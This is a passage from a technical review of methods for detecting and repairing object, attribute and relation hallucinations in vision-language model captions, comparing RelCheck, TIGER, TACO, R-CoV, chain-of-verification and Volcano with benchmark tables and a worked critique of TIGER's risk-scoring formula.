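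The full system gets about 187 more answers right than Qwen3-VL alone. This is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. Mao and colleagues describe this over-correction as limited, but the same net gain could come from 200 corrections and 13 over-corrections or from 400 and 213. The difference matters for repair because each over-correction replaces a user's right answer with a wrong one.

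The whole process takes 18.75 seconds per question, compared with 0.78 for the model alone. Most of the accuracy gain comes from the first round, which brings accuracy to 89.28%. A second round on 4,978 of the questions raises it to 89.45%, and a third on 477 of them does not raise it further.

These tests reveal little about repairing long text. Every answer in them is "Yes" or "No", so the only possible repair is to swap one word for the other. Kestrel never has to remove a clause while keeping the rest of a sentence, and it has no opportunity to add a new detail. The prompt also supplies the type of claim. In a caption with twenty claims, the system would have to identify each claim's type, and any claim it misclassified would go to the wrong tool.

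### Evidence about relations

Finding a man and a dog in a photo doesn't establish that the dog is at his feet. Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, add two kinds of evidence about relations to a pipeline modelled on Woodpecker. One is a list of triples from RelTR, a model that extracts them directly from the image. The other is geometry. If $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are the centres of two boxes, measured from the top left corner as fractions of the image's width and height, then

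$$
\text{1 is left of 2 if } x_1 < x_2 - 0.08,\qquad
\text{1 is above 2 if } y_1 < y_2 - 0.08.
$$

The 0.08 margin prevents verdicts on objects that are nearly level. Under a third rule, one object counts as on or inside another if its box fits within the other's, with a 5% tolerance.

In one example, a caption says that a cat is holding a hat. Both objects are in the image and the hat is the right colour, so the usual checks find nothing wrong. RelTR returns (cat, wearing, hat) with a confidence of 0.82, and the hat's bounding box overlaps the cat's and lies above it. The corrector, GPT-5.4, changes "holding" to "wearing".

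2D bounding boxes don't show depth. A truck whose box touches the man's might be twenty metres behind him, so the prompt instructs the corrector to ignore box geometry for "in front of" and "behind". It also states that RelTR's list may be incomplete, so a missing triple is not evidence against a claim.

RelCheck discards a correction that changes fewer than 3 or more than 50 characters and returns the original text. The repair of the example draft changes 40 characters, so it would pass. But changing "two" to "ten" changes only two characters, and changing "on" to "in" changes one, so RelCheck would reject both. Fixing several errors in a long caption could exceed the upper limit, and the reader would then get the original with every error still in it.

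Patil and colleagues tested RelCheck on the first version of LLaVA, using the same four parts of MME.

| Part | Uncorrected | Woodpecker-style | RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 130.0 | 185.0 | 195.0 |
| Count | 58.3 | 146.7 | 146.7 |
| Position | 50.0 | 103.3 | 135.0 |
| Colour | 55.0 | 150.0 | 153.3 |
| Total | 293.3 | 585.0 | 630.0 |

RelCheck uses a stronger corrector than the Woodpecker-style version, but that doesn't explain the improvement. With the stronger corrector and no relational evidence, the total was 580.0. Adding geometry brought it to 618.3, and adding RelTR's triples brought it to 630.0. The position questions are about left and right, which suits the geometric rules.

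The evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. RelCheck and the Woodpecker-style system gave different results on only 35 of the 240 questions. RelCheck was right on 21 of them and the other system on 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between RelCheck and the version with the stronger corrector but no relational evidence was statistically significant (p = 0.025). On the eight position questions that RelCheck got wrong and the Woodpecker-style system got right, the geometry was correct but the corrector didn't follow it. Chen and colleagues found the same failure with GPT-4V two years earlier.

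### Replacing the model with a detector

TIGER normally has the vision-language model list the facts in the image. Zhao and colleagues replaced that list with Grounding DINO's detections and left the rest of the system unchanged. They measured the results on COCO with CHAIR and with BERTScore, which compares a caption's meaning with that of human-written captions.

| Source of facts | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | BERTScore |
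|---|---|---|---|
| None (unrepaired captions) | 7.0% | 6.9% | 0.588 |
| Grounding DINO | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, the model itself | 5.0% | 3.5% | 0.643 |

The difference in CHAIR-s is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two sources are about equally good at removing false objects. The detector's result is somewhat disappointing, because CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 object categories and Grounding DINO is very reliable on those.

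The difference in BERTScore is much larger than the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to information missing from the detections. A list of objects has no entry for "red shirt" or "man riding skateboard", so a correct claim of that kind matches nothing and can look as doubtful as a false one. They say the detections also lack counts, although Woodpecker gets them by counting the same detector's boxes. A detector is therefore more useful as one source of evidence among several than as a replacement for the model's description.

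### When the tool is wrong

Detectors often miss small or partly hidden objects, which makes true claims about those objects look false. In Patil and colleagues' POPE test, LLaVA correctly said yes to 98.2% of the 250 questions about objects that were present (about 245) before correction with RelCheck, and to 79.6% (199) afterward. Accuracy on the adversarial questions still rose from 62.2% to 81.4%, because LLaVA had also been saying yes to most of the questions about absent objects.

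This trade-off looks better on POPE than it would in captions, because half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. Suppose a set of captions mentions 1,000 objects and 100 of them aren't in the image, a rate within the range Han and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5. A detector that misses a fifth of the real objects would wrongly flag 180 of them. Even if it also caught all 100 absent ones, nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The real proportion is probably lower, since captions tend to mention prominent objects, which are easier to detect. But a system that deleted every object its detector failed to find could easily remove more true mentions than false ones.

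Errors can also get through when the detector misses an object. Without a box for the dog, a system can't crop the image to check the dog's colour or compare its position with the man's. Patil and colleagues say RelCheck's main limitation is that it leaves some false claims about position uncorrected because the detector missed one of the objects.

Lowering the detection threshold finds more of the real objects but also accepts more false matches. Suppose the detector gives a brown bag at the man's feet a score of 0.30 as a dog. With a threshold of 0.35, the system would reject the match and flag the dog in the draft. With a threshold of 0.25, it would accept the match, and the hallucinated dog would pass the check with a box around the bag as supposed evidence. Counts can also go wrong. If the detector draws separate boxes around the cab and the trailer of one truck, it counts three trucks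 instead of two, which matches the draft's mistake.

One threshold can't prevent both kinds of error, so some systems add a second check. Kestrel's second search, at 0.35, can find objects the first one missed, and the vision-language model still judges the results. RelCheck can use RelTR's triples as additional evidence that an object exists, and Patil and colleagues think this explains RelCheck's gain on existence questions. Each extra model adds time and can make mistakes. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists reliance on external models and limited efficiency as remaining problems.

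Even a detector that never missed a visible object couldn't distinguish a contradicted claim from an unsupported one. It would return no boxes both when the street clearly has no dog and when a wall might be hiding one, and Woodpecker would write "There is no dog" in both cases.

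## Checking claims with the model's own judgement

The vision-language model that wrote the draft can also verify it, which avoids running a second model. Unlike a detector, which can only search for objects, it can judge any claim it can read, such as "the man is leaning on a truck". The drawback is that this model made the errors it is now checking for. It can still catch some of them, because checking a claim is a different task from writing a description. While drafting, the model may add a dog because it has just mentioned a man on a street with a coffee. When it is asked only whether there is a dog, it has little besides the image to rely on.

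### One yes-or-no question per claim

*IntroConformal* shows the model the image and a single claim, and asks "Based on the image, is the following statement true?" The method doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply, and computes

$$
S(c)=\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid I,c)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid I,c)+P(\text{No}\mid I,c)}
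$$

for a claim $c$ and an image $I$. Dividing by the sum leaves out whatever probability goes to other words. If the claim is "there are three trucks" and the model gives "Yes" 0.45 and "No" 0.15, the score is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. This takes one pass through the model per claim. It needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

A useful score should be higher for true claims than for false ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for five models' descriptions of COCO photos, next to those of CLIP as an outside verifier:

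| Model | AUROC, Yes/No score | AUROC, CLIP | Mean Yes/No score, true claims | Mean Yes/No score, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.860 | 0.658 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.763 | 0.523 | 0.851 | 0.611 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.739 | 0.512 | 0.917 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.716 | 0.519 | 0.831 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.933 | 0.765 |

The model's own judgement beats CLIP every time, but CLIP does barely better than guessing for four of the five models. *IntroConformal* didn't test a detector in the same role, but it did test two other signals from inside the model, and both worked less well than asking the model about the claim directly. The probability of the claim's own words gave AUROCs between 0.531 and 0.611. The other signal, how similar the model's internal representation of the claim stays between its middle and last layers, did worse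 still (0.488 to 0.576).

The last column shows why the score is better for ranking claims than for accepting or rejecting them. Qwen3-VL's false claims average 0.765. Since no score can exceed 1, more than half of them must have scored above 0.5. A verifier that accepted every claim for which "Yes" was more likely than "No" would therefore accept most of that model's false claims. The cut-off has to be much higher, and choosing it is a separate problem.

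It is less clear why the AUROC is lowest for the newest model, Qwen3-VL. Perhaps it no longer makes the mistakes that are easy to spot, and fails to detect the remaining ones even when it checks. Errors in the labels, which come from GPT-4o, may also lower the AUROC. The paper's filtering results imply that fewer than a tenth of Qwen3-VL's claims were false, compared with about a third of LLaVA's. When false claims are that rare, true claims mislabelled as false make up a larger share of the claims labelled false, which pulls the AUROC toward 0.5.

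A low Yes/No score can mean either that the photo contradicts the claim or that it merely fails to support it, and the same is true when a detector finds nothing. Kestrel's prompt at least lets the model distinguish the two cases by including a third label for insufficient evidence.

### Asking in several wordings

The answer to a single question can depend on how someone phrases it. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, tried to average this out with a system called TACO. A language model (Claude, in their tests) turns the draft into yes/no questions about single facts and writes several paraphrases of each. The vision-language model answers all of them, and the majority answer $\bar a$ wins. With answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to the $n$ paraphrases, TACO measures confidence in one of two ways:

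$$
C_{\text{consistency}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[a_i=\bar a],\qquad
C_{\text{confidence}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[a_i=\bar a]\;p(a_i),
$$

where $p(a_i)$ is the probability the model gave to its answer. Suppose the model answers five versions of "Is there a dog?" with four noes, at probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one yes. The majority answer is no, with a consistency of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.6. The first measure needs only the answers, so it also works with services that hide probabilities. Finally, Claude rewrites the draft to fit the majority answers, without seeing the image.

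Liu and colleagues paraphrased the question because sampling a yes/no answer several times produces too little variation. On POPE, the answers to different paraphrases disagreed more often when the majority answer was wrong, so disagreement can be used to flag likely errors.

They tested full descriptions on AMBER, a benchmark that checks which objects a model mentions:

| Model | False objects among those mentioned | Descriptions with a hallucination | Objects in the image that the description covers |
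|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.7% → 6.4% | 49.5% → 28.8% | 51.1% → 49.0% |
| CogVLM2 | 11.3% → 7.7% | 50.9% → 37.1% | 61.9% → 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.7% → 5.3% | 34.8% → 28.4% | 63.3% → 61.9% |

(The Qwen row uses the consistency measure and the other two use the confidence measure.)

TACO helped all three models, though it helped Qwen2.5-VL the least. Coverage fell slightly for each model, so the repair also removed mentions of some objects that were in the image.

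TACO's effect is partly to reduce the models' bias towards answering yes. On HallusionBench, a set of deliberately tricky questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes about 12 percentage points too often, and TACO brought this close to zero. But CogVLM2 went from answering yes 17 points too often to 7 or 8 points too rarely. In a repair system, this new bias would lead to over-correction. CogVLM2's accuracy on POPE's random questions also fell, from 88.5% to 87.4%.

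Paraphrasing helps most on hard questions. Adding it raised LLaVA's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions from 81.7% to 84.9%, but on random questions only from 89.0% to 89.3%. It also requires more calls. With five paraphrases per claim, the vision-language model would have to give 40 answers to check the eight claims in the example draft.

The verifier should not reword a claim as a negative question. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM2 often gave inconsistent or random answers to questions like "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. If a draft says that the street has no cars, the verifier should ask whether there are cars and reverse the answer.

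### Asking without naming the object

"Is there a dog?" contains the word "dog", which may itself push a model toward yes. Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoV*, get around this by having the model describe part of the image and then looking for the object in the description. For the dog in the example draft, their method would work like this:

1. The model gives the coordinates of a box around the dog. It returns a box even if there is no dog.
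2. A program draws the box on the photo as a thin red outline. The model describes that region seven times, from a prompt that includes the coordinates but not the word "dog".
3. GPT-3.5 checks each description for a dog. The score is the share of descriptions that mention one, and the method flags the dog if this share is below 0.1. One mention in seven would be 0.14, so the dog stays unless all seven descriptions leave it out.
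4. GPT-3.5 rewrites the draft without the flagged objects.

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 included a handbag in its output that wasn't in the photo. When the method prompted the model for the handbag's location, it drew a box around a hand. The model's descriptions of the hand didn't mention a handbag, so the method removed the handbag from the output.

On COCO captions, this reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 52.0% to 30.0% and its CHAIR-i from 16.2% to 8.7%. For the stronger Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR-s fell from 42.0% to 30.0% and CHAIR-i from 8.3% to 6.9%. An F1 score that also counts how many of the real objects a caption mentions rose for both models, so shorter captions alone don't explain the improvement. But the sample may be small. All of the paper's CHAIR-s percentages are even whole numbers, as expected from 50 captions, and with a sample of that size the improvement for Qwen2.5-VL would amount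 to six captions.

The method is sensitive to its settings. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 flagged many real objects and lowered LLaVA's average accuracy on POPE from 91.6% to 87.0%, the same as without the method. Cropping the photo to the box gave an accuracy of 83.9%, which is worse than not using the method, apparently because the crop removes surroundings the model needs to recognise objects. Giving the verifier only the part of the photo relevant to a claim can therefore reduce accuracy, at least when the model draws the box itself.

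Other ways of cropping may work better. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) enlarges regions the model paid little attention to, at several magnifications, and asks a specific question about each crop. It reports a gain of 4.7 points on adversarial POPE questions, but for only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Xie and colleagues check only whether objects exist. In the example, their method could remove the dog but would not correct "three trucks", because any description of that part of the photo would mention trucks.

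### When the checker can see the draft

In the methods above, the model judges a claim or describes a region without the rest of the draft in view. This precaution comes from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), which deals only with text. In its method, a language model writes a draft, plans questions to test it, answers them, and revises the draft to fit the answers. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, one question is "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The model often answers correctly that she was born in Chicago, even though it got the list wrong.

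They compared three ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model plans and answers them in one go, with the draft still in its input. In the two-step version, it answers them in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, each question gets a prompt of its own. This is the share of correct names in the lists that Llama 65B produced for two sets of questions:

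| Version | People by profession and birthplace (56 questions) | Wikipedia categories (55 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, no checking | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Checking helped even with the draft in the model's context, but it helped more when the draft was hidden. Dhuliawala and colleagues' explanation is that models tend to repeat their own hallucinations when these are in their context. On the first set, however, the average number of correct names per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

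Even with the draft hidden, chain-of-verification can miss most of the false claims in a model's image descriptions. In a comparison that *IntroConformal* takes from earlier work, the method filtered out 37.0% of the false claims in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, while Woodpecker, which uses a detector, filtered out 59.1%.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Volcano*, took the opposite approach and let the checker read everything. Their model receives the image $I$, the question $Q$ and its current answer $R$, and writes a critique $F$ in ordinary language:

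$$
F=M(I,Q,R),\qquad R'=M(I,Q,R,F).
$$

It then compares the revised answer $R'$ with the old one and keeps whichever it judges better, for up to three rounds. The order of the two answers is random so that position doesn't affect the choice. The joint critique lets the model comment on exactly what it wrote. But a model that has just read "a brown dog sleeps at his feet" may look at a brown bag and criticise the draft for omitting the dog's collar. Sanogo and Ardiccioni describe a related failure, in which a model given a plain instruction to double-check its answer defends it instead.

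Volcano is not just a prompt. Lee and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on critiques that GPT-3.5 had written with access to written image details and the correct answers. They then measured the share of hallucinated answers on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench:

| Version (7B) | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55% |
| Volcano, first answer only | 52% |
| Volcano, critique and revision, always accepting the revision | 56% |
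| Volcano, with the choice between old and new | 49% |

With so few questions, the gap between 52% and 56% is only about four answers. Still, revising gave no benefit until the model could reject its own revisions. Lee and colleagues suggest that it is easier for a model to tell a right answer from a wrong one than to produce the right one.

### Listing the facts before the draft exists

TIGER replaces the joint critique with two separate lists. Before writing any draft, the model lists the facts it detects in the image as triples, so the draft can't influence this list. The list, called the observation graph, stays fixed throughout the repair. After each version of the text, the model lists that text's claims without looking at the image. A program compares the two lists and selects the claims with the weakest support or the clearest conflict.

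Zhao and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this on 1,000 COCO photos, each showing one thing without another that often accompanies it, such as a kitchen without a knife or water without a boat. Listing facts one by one cut mentions of the absent object about 2.6-fold compared with free description. This result supports the list format but not hiding the draft, because the model had no draft in either case.

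Their second probe looked at the feedback itself. They ran five rounds of repair with three kinds of feedback and counted how often it mentioned the absent object:

- With a joint critique, it did so for 5% of the photos.
- With text feedback that the model wrote from the two separate lists, it did so for 4%.
- With TIGER's ranked feedback, it did so for 2%.

The difference between 5% and 4% is ten photos and could be chance. The drop to 2% is less likely to be chance, but it is partly due to the counting method. Every appearance of the word counts, so "there is no boat" counts the same as "the boat is white". Ranked feedback consists only of suspect claims, so any mention of the boat there is probably justified. It also contains only the riskiest fifth of the draft's claims, so there is less text in which the word could appear.

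The most direct test is what happens to the captions. Zhao and colleagues compared four levels: no repair, naive feedback (the joint critique), text feedback from separate lists, and ranked feedback. They ran the comparison on their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and on three commercial models. These are the CHAIR-s results on COCO:

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Omni | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
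|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Naive | 8.0% | 12.0% | 1.7% | 10.5% |
| Text, from separate lists | about 7% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| Ranked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Naive self-correction made two of the four models worse, made no difference to GPT-5.5, and helped Gemini. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rise from 7.0% to 8.0% is about the size of the variation between runs. The drop in its BERTScore from 0.588 to 0.528 is firmer evidence of harm, since it is about 20 times the variation between runs. On the three commercial models, however, naive self-correction raised BERTScore slightly or moderately. Self-correction with the draft in view is therefore unreliable, but these results don't show that it usually does damage.

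The benefit of separate lists also varies by model. For Claude Haiku, the lists account for nearly all of the improvement over naive feedback. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they only returned CHAIR-s to its level without repair, and the ranking produced all of the reduction below that. Gemini had slightly fewer captions with false objects under text feedback than under naive feedback, but its BERTScore fell from 0.542 to 0.459.

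It's also hard to say how much of the harm comes from seeing the draft, because text feedback differs from naive feedback in two ways: the model reads the image without the draft, and it works from lists of short facts. No test separates these effects by having the model list the facts with the draft in view. Another result in the same paper suggests that the wording of the critique also matters. Zhao and colleagues ran Volcano's prompts on Qwen2.5-Omni without Volcano's training. The critique is still joint, but the prompt asks for the specific object, attribute, number or relation that is wrong. CHAIR-s stayed at 7.0% and CHAIR-i fell from 6.9% to 4.2%.

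### Errors that survive a separate check

Hiding the draft keeps the checker from copying a mistake, but the checker may still make the same mistake itself. If the model mistakes a brown bag at the man's feet for a dog, it may put a dog in both the observation graph and the draft. Because the two agree, the ranking then places the false claim among the safest. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same objection to chain-of-verification for text, where a model without outside information may confirm its own wrong answer.

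*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes this as a notable limitation in engineering, where correct answers depend on detailed and often updated information.

A lower error rate in the list doesn't show how often the list repeats the draft's errors. Suppose that, across 100 photos without dogs, a model mentions a dog in 10 when it writes freely and in 4 when it lists facts. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the list would repeat, on average, 0.4 of the draft's 10 false mentions (4% of 10). If the 4 photos were all among the 10, the list would repeat 4 of them. False mentions fall 2.5-fold in both cases, but the check misses ten times as many errors in the second.

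The model is likely to repeat some of its mistakes when it checks them, because it is looking at the same photo. Whatever made the bag look like a dog is still there, and the model still has the associations it learned in training. In the Yes/No scores, Qwen3-VL leaned toward "Yes" on more than half of its false claims, even though it judged each one without the rest of the draft. The wording of the question may account for some of that, since it names the thing in doubt. R-CoV's region descriptions avoid the leading question, but a model that mistakes the bag for a dog will also describe a dog there.

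Paraphrasing has the same limit. It helps when the model's answer changes with the wording. If the model is consistently wrong about the bag, it answers yes to all five paraphrases, and TACO reports a consistency of 1.

A verifier with different weaknesses can catch some of these errors if it is also good at the task. CLIP is independent of the model that wrote the draft, but it separates true from false claims less well than that model does. Replacing TIGER's own list of facts with Grounding DINO's detections didn't reduce false objects any further. That doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because TIGER's repair prompt tells the original model to recheck the photo and keep any flagged claim that the image supports. Even if the detector finds no dog and the system flags the claim, the original model can misidentify something in the bag as a dog again and leave the claim in the text.

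## Ranking claims by support and conflict

A repair system that edited every claim its verifier doubted would change many correct claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measured this on answers written from text documents. Its verifier used the same Yes/No score as *IntroConformal* and ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881. But when it flagged every claim that scored below 0.5, human annotators had found nothing wrong with 1,549 of the 2,584 flagged claims that could be checked. The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in its repair set that annotators had marked as free of hallucinations.

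Their figures also show why it helps to start at the top of the ranking. With a stricter cut-off of 0.1, the verifier would flag 2,050 claims, 46% of them hallucinated. The looser cut-off flags another 534 claims, of which 83 (16%) are hallucinated. That is no better than picking claims at random, since 17% of all the claims they checked were hallucinated.

An edit is worth making only if it is more likely to fix an error than to cause one. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) applies this idea to answers about financial documents. It uses trial runs to estimate how often each kind of edit recovers an error and how often it damages something correct, and it keeps the draft if no edit has a positive expected gain. In a simple version of such a rule, $p$ is the chance that a claim is wrong, $\rho$ the chance that an edit fixes a wrong claim, and $\delta$ the chance that it spoils a right one.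 The edit is worthwhile if

$$
p\,\rho > (1-p)\,\delta .
$$

If edits fix 60% of wrong claims and spoil 10% of right ones, a claim is worth editing only if its chance of being wrong is above about 14%.

Work on images also supports checking and correcting selectively. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model to check its answer helps on only some inputs, and its method runs the check only when the model seems uncertain. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) rewrites only the riskiest object mentions, because broader correction can shorten answers and remove mentions of real objects.

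Ranking can also save computation. Checking only the two riskiest claims in the example draft would cut TACO's 40 answers to 10.

### How TIGER calculates risk

TIGER compares each triple from the draft with the observation graph, the list of facts that the model extracted from the image before writing. A small text encoder turns each field of a triple into a vector. The similarity of two fields is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to 0. For a claim $f$ and an observed fact $g$, let $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_o$ be the similarities of their subjects, relations and objects. The similarity of the two triples is the mean:

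$$
\text{sim}(f,g)=\tfrac13(\sigma_s+\sigma_p+\sigma_o).
$$

Zhao and colleagues compare the fields separately because "man riding horse" and "horse riding man" get almost the same vector when encoded whole.

A claim needs only one matching fact, so its direct support is its best match in the observation graph:

$$
s_0(f)=\max_g\,\text{sim}(f,g).
$$

The list may have gaps, though. If it includes the man's coffee but not his shirt, the true claim about the shirt has little direct support. TIGER therefore lets a claim borrow support from other claims in the draft about the same entity. Each link multiplies the borrowed support by 0.7, and a claim can borrow across up to three links. If $d$ is the number of links between $f$ and $f'$, with $d=0$ for the claim itself, then

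$$
s(f)=\max_{f'}\;0.7^{\,d}\,s_0(f').
$$

Conflict is meant to be high when a claim and an observed fact have the same subject and relation but different objects:

$$
c(f)=\max_g\;\tfrac12(\sigma_s+\sigma_p)(1-\sigma_o).
$$

Conflict doesn't spread along links, since a mistake about a man's height is no reason to doubt his hat. The risk score combines the two:

$$
r(f)=(1-s(f))+\lambda\,c(f).
$$

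The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 for captions. TIGER flags the riskiest share $\alpha$ of the claims, rounding the number up. With the usual $\alpha=0.2$, it flags two claims out of eight. The score covers only how likely a claim is to be wrong, not how much harm the error would do.

As an illustration, suppose the draft says that a bridge is collapsed and the observation graph contains (bridge, is, intact). The subjects and relations match exactly. If the similarity between "collapsed" and "intact" is 0.2, then

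$$
s=\frac{1+1+0.2}{3}=0.733,\qquad c=1\times(1-0.2)=0.8,\qquad r=0.267+0.5\times0.8=0.667.
$$

The 0.2 is an assumption, not a measurement from the encoder.

### Scoring the example draft

The ranking can go wrong on the example draft. Suppose the model lists only four facts from the photo: (man, exists in, image), (man, holding, coffee), (trucks, exists in, image) and (trucks, count, 2). Suppose also, again only for illustration, that the similarity is 0.6 between "2" and "3", 0.3 between "dog" and "man", and 0 between all other fields that differ. Claims with the same subject count as linked.

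| Claim | Correct? | Support | Conflict | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (man, wearing, red shirt) | yes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| (man, beside, trucks) | yes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| (dog, is, brown) | no | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| (dog, sleeping at, man's feet) | no | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| (trucks, count, 3) | no | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| (dog, exists in, image) | no | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| (man, exists in, image) | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
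| (man, holding, coffee) | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

TIGER would flag two correct claims, the red shirt and the man's position beside the trucks, and miss all four errors. The top four scores are nearly tied, so small changes in the similarities could reorder them. But the low scores for the dog's existence and the third truck result more from the formula than from the exact similarity values.

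The dog's existence gets high support because all existence triples have the same relation and object. The triple (dog, exists in, image) matches (man, exists in, image) on both, so its support is (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.77, although the model detected no dog. If the observation graph contains any existence triple, the support for an absent object's existence can't fall below two-thirds. The dog and man triples don't conflict either, because conflict requires different objects and the object of both is "image". The dog's colour and posture then get support of 0.7 × 0.77 = 0.54 from its supposed existence.

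The conflict scores have a different problem. The claim that the man is holding a coffee matches an observed fact word for word, but it also has the same subject as (man, exists in, image) and a different object. Its conflict is therefore ½(1 + 0)(1 − 0) = 0.5, even though a man can be in a photo and hold a coffee. Zhao and colleagues write that a mismatch in the subjects or the relations suppresses the conflict, but the formula averages the two similarities, so a match on either one is enough for half the maximum. In the example, this adds 0.25 to the risk of every claim about the man or the trucks, which are in the photo, and only 0.075 to claims about the dog, which isn't.

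*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026), which compares claims from different attempts at a reasoning problem, avoids this mistake. Its judge model labels two claims as incomparable if they concern different quantities, entities or predicates, and such pairs can't trigger a repair. A simpler fix for TIGER might be to multiply the subject and relation similarities instead of averaging them. The bridge would still score 0.667, but the two true claims at the top of the table would drop to 0.30, and the dog's colour and posture would lead with 0.46. The published tests don't include this variant.

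A fuller observation graph would also help. TIGER's prompt asks for 8 to 20 facts, so four is unusually few. If the model had also listed the red shirt and the man's position, the risk of both true claims would fall to 0.25, and TIGER would flag the dog's colour and posture. Even if the repair removed only those two details and left "dog" in the text, the next round would flag the three trucks and the dog, two of the remaining six claims, so TIGER would reach all four errors in two rounds.

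The scores also depend on whether the model writes an existence triple for the dog in the draft. TIGER's prompt is inconsistent about this. One example turns "The dog is on top of the car" into (dog, on, car) alone, while another, about a man cooking, includes a triple for the man's existence. Without (dog, exists in, image), the claims about the dog's colour and posture would get no support from another claim, and their risk would rise from 0.54 to 0.98. This may be partly why TIGER removes many absent objects in practice.

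### The final look at the image

A wrong flag doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong edit. In the repair step, the model receives the image, the current text and the flagged claims. Its instructions are to correct a flagged claim that contradicts the image, keep one that the image supports, and remove one that the model can neither verify nor replace. In the example, the model should keep the claim about the red shirt because the image supports it.

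TIGER can treat a missing fact as a reason for suspicion because its model then checks the photo again before making any edit. RelCheck's language model has only written evidence to consult, so Patil and colleagues instruct it not to treat a missing fact as suspicious.

The final look can't correct errors that TIGER didn't flag, because the prompt also forbids changes to unflagged claims, except small edits for coherence. The dog and the third truck would therefore stay in the text after the first round, and might stay through all five. If the model keeps both flagged claims, the text doesn't change, and the same triples get the same scores in the next round. TIGER's published procedure doesn't exclude claims that the model has already rechecked, so it would flag the red shirt and the man's position again. The model extracts the triples again each round with some randomness, which could break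 the cycle, but skipping claims that have already passed would be more reliable.

Checking the image also fails to protect some true claims from revision. Results got worse when Zhao and colleagues removed the links between claims. They attribute this to facts with only indirect support being "over-flagged and revised away".

### Similar words with different meanings

The bridge example works because "collapsed" and "intact" have a low assumed similarity. When the subject and relation match exactly, and no other fact gives more support or conflict, the risk simplifies to

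$$
r=(1-\sigma_o)\left(\tfrac13+\lambda\right).
$$

If the similarity were 0.7 instead of 0.2, the risk for "collapsed" would be only 0.25, the same as for the coffee that the man really is holding.

Such a high similarity is plausible. Encoders learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in the same contexts. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that pairs like "hot" and "cold", or "cat" and "dog", can look as similar as synonyms. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a deployed program that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The program caught none of 56 changes in meaning. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96. The program did worst on weakened obligations and changed quantities.

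Frias compared whole sentences, where the many unchanged words help keep the similarity high. TIGER's separate fields avoid some of this effect. The results also depend on the encoder. When the amount of shared wording was the same, the best two encoders Frias tested distinguished reversals from paraphrases with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. These tests were small and don't establish how TIGER's encoder handles "intact" and "collapsed" or "2" and "3".

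A better encoder wouldn't fix errors in the relation. RelCheck gives the example of a cat "holding" the hat it is wearing. Both triples have "hat" as their object, so their conflict is 0, and the two matching fields give the false claim a support of at least two-thirds. The same happens when a claim confuses "left of" with "right of".

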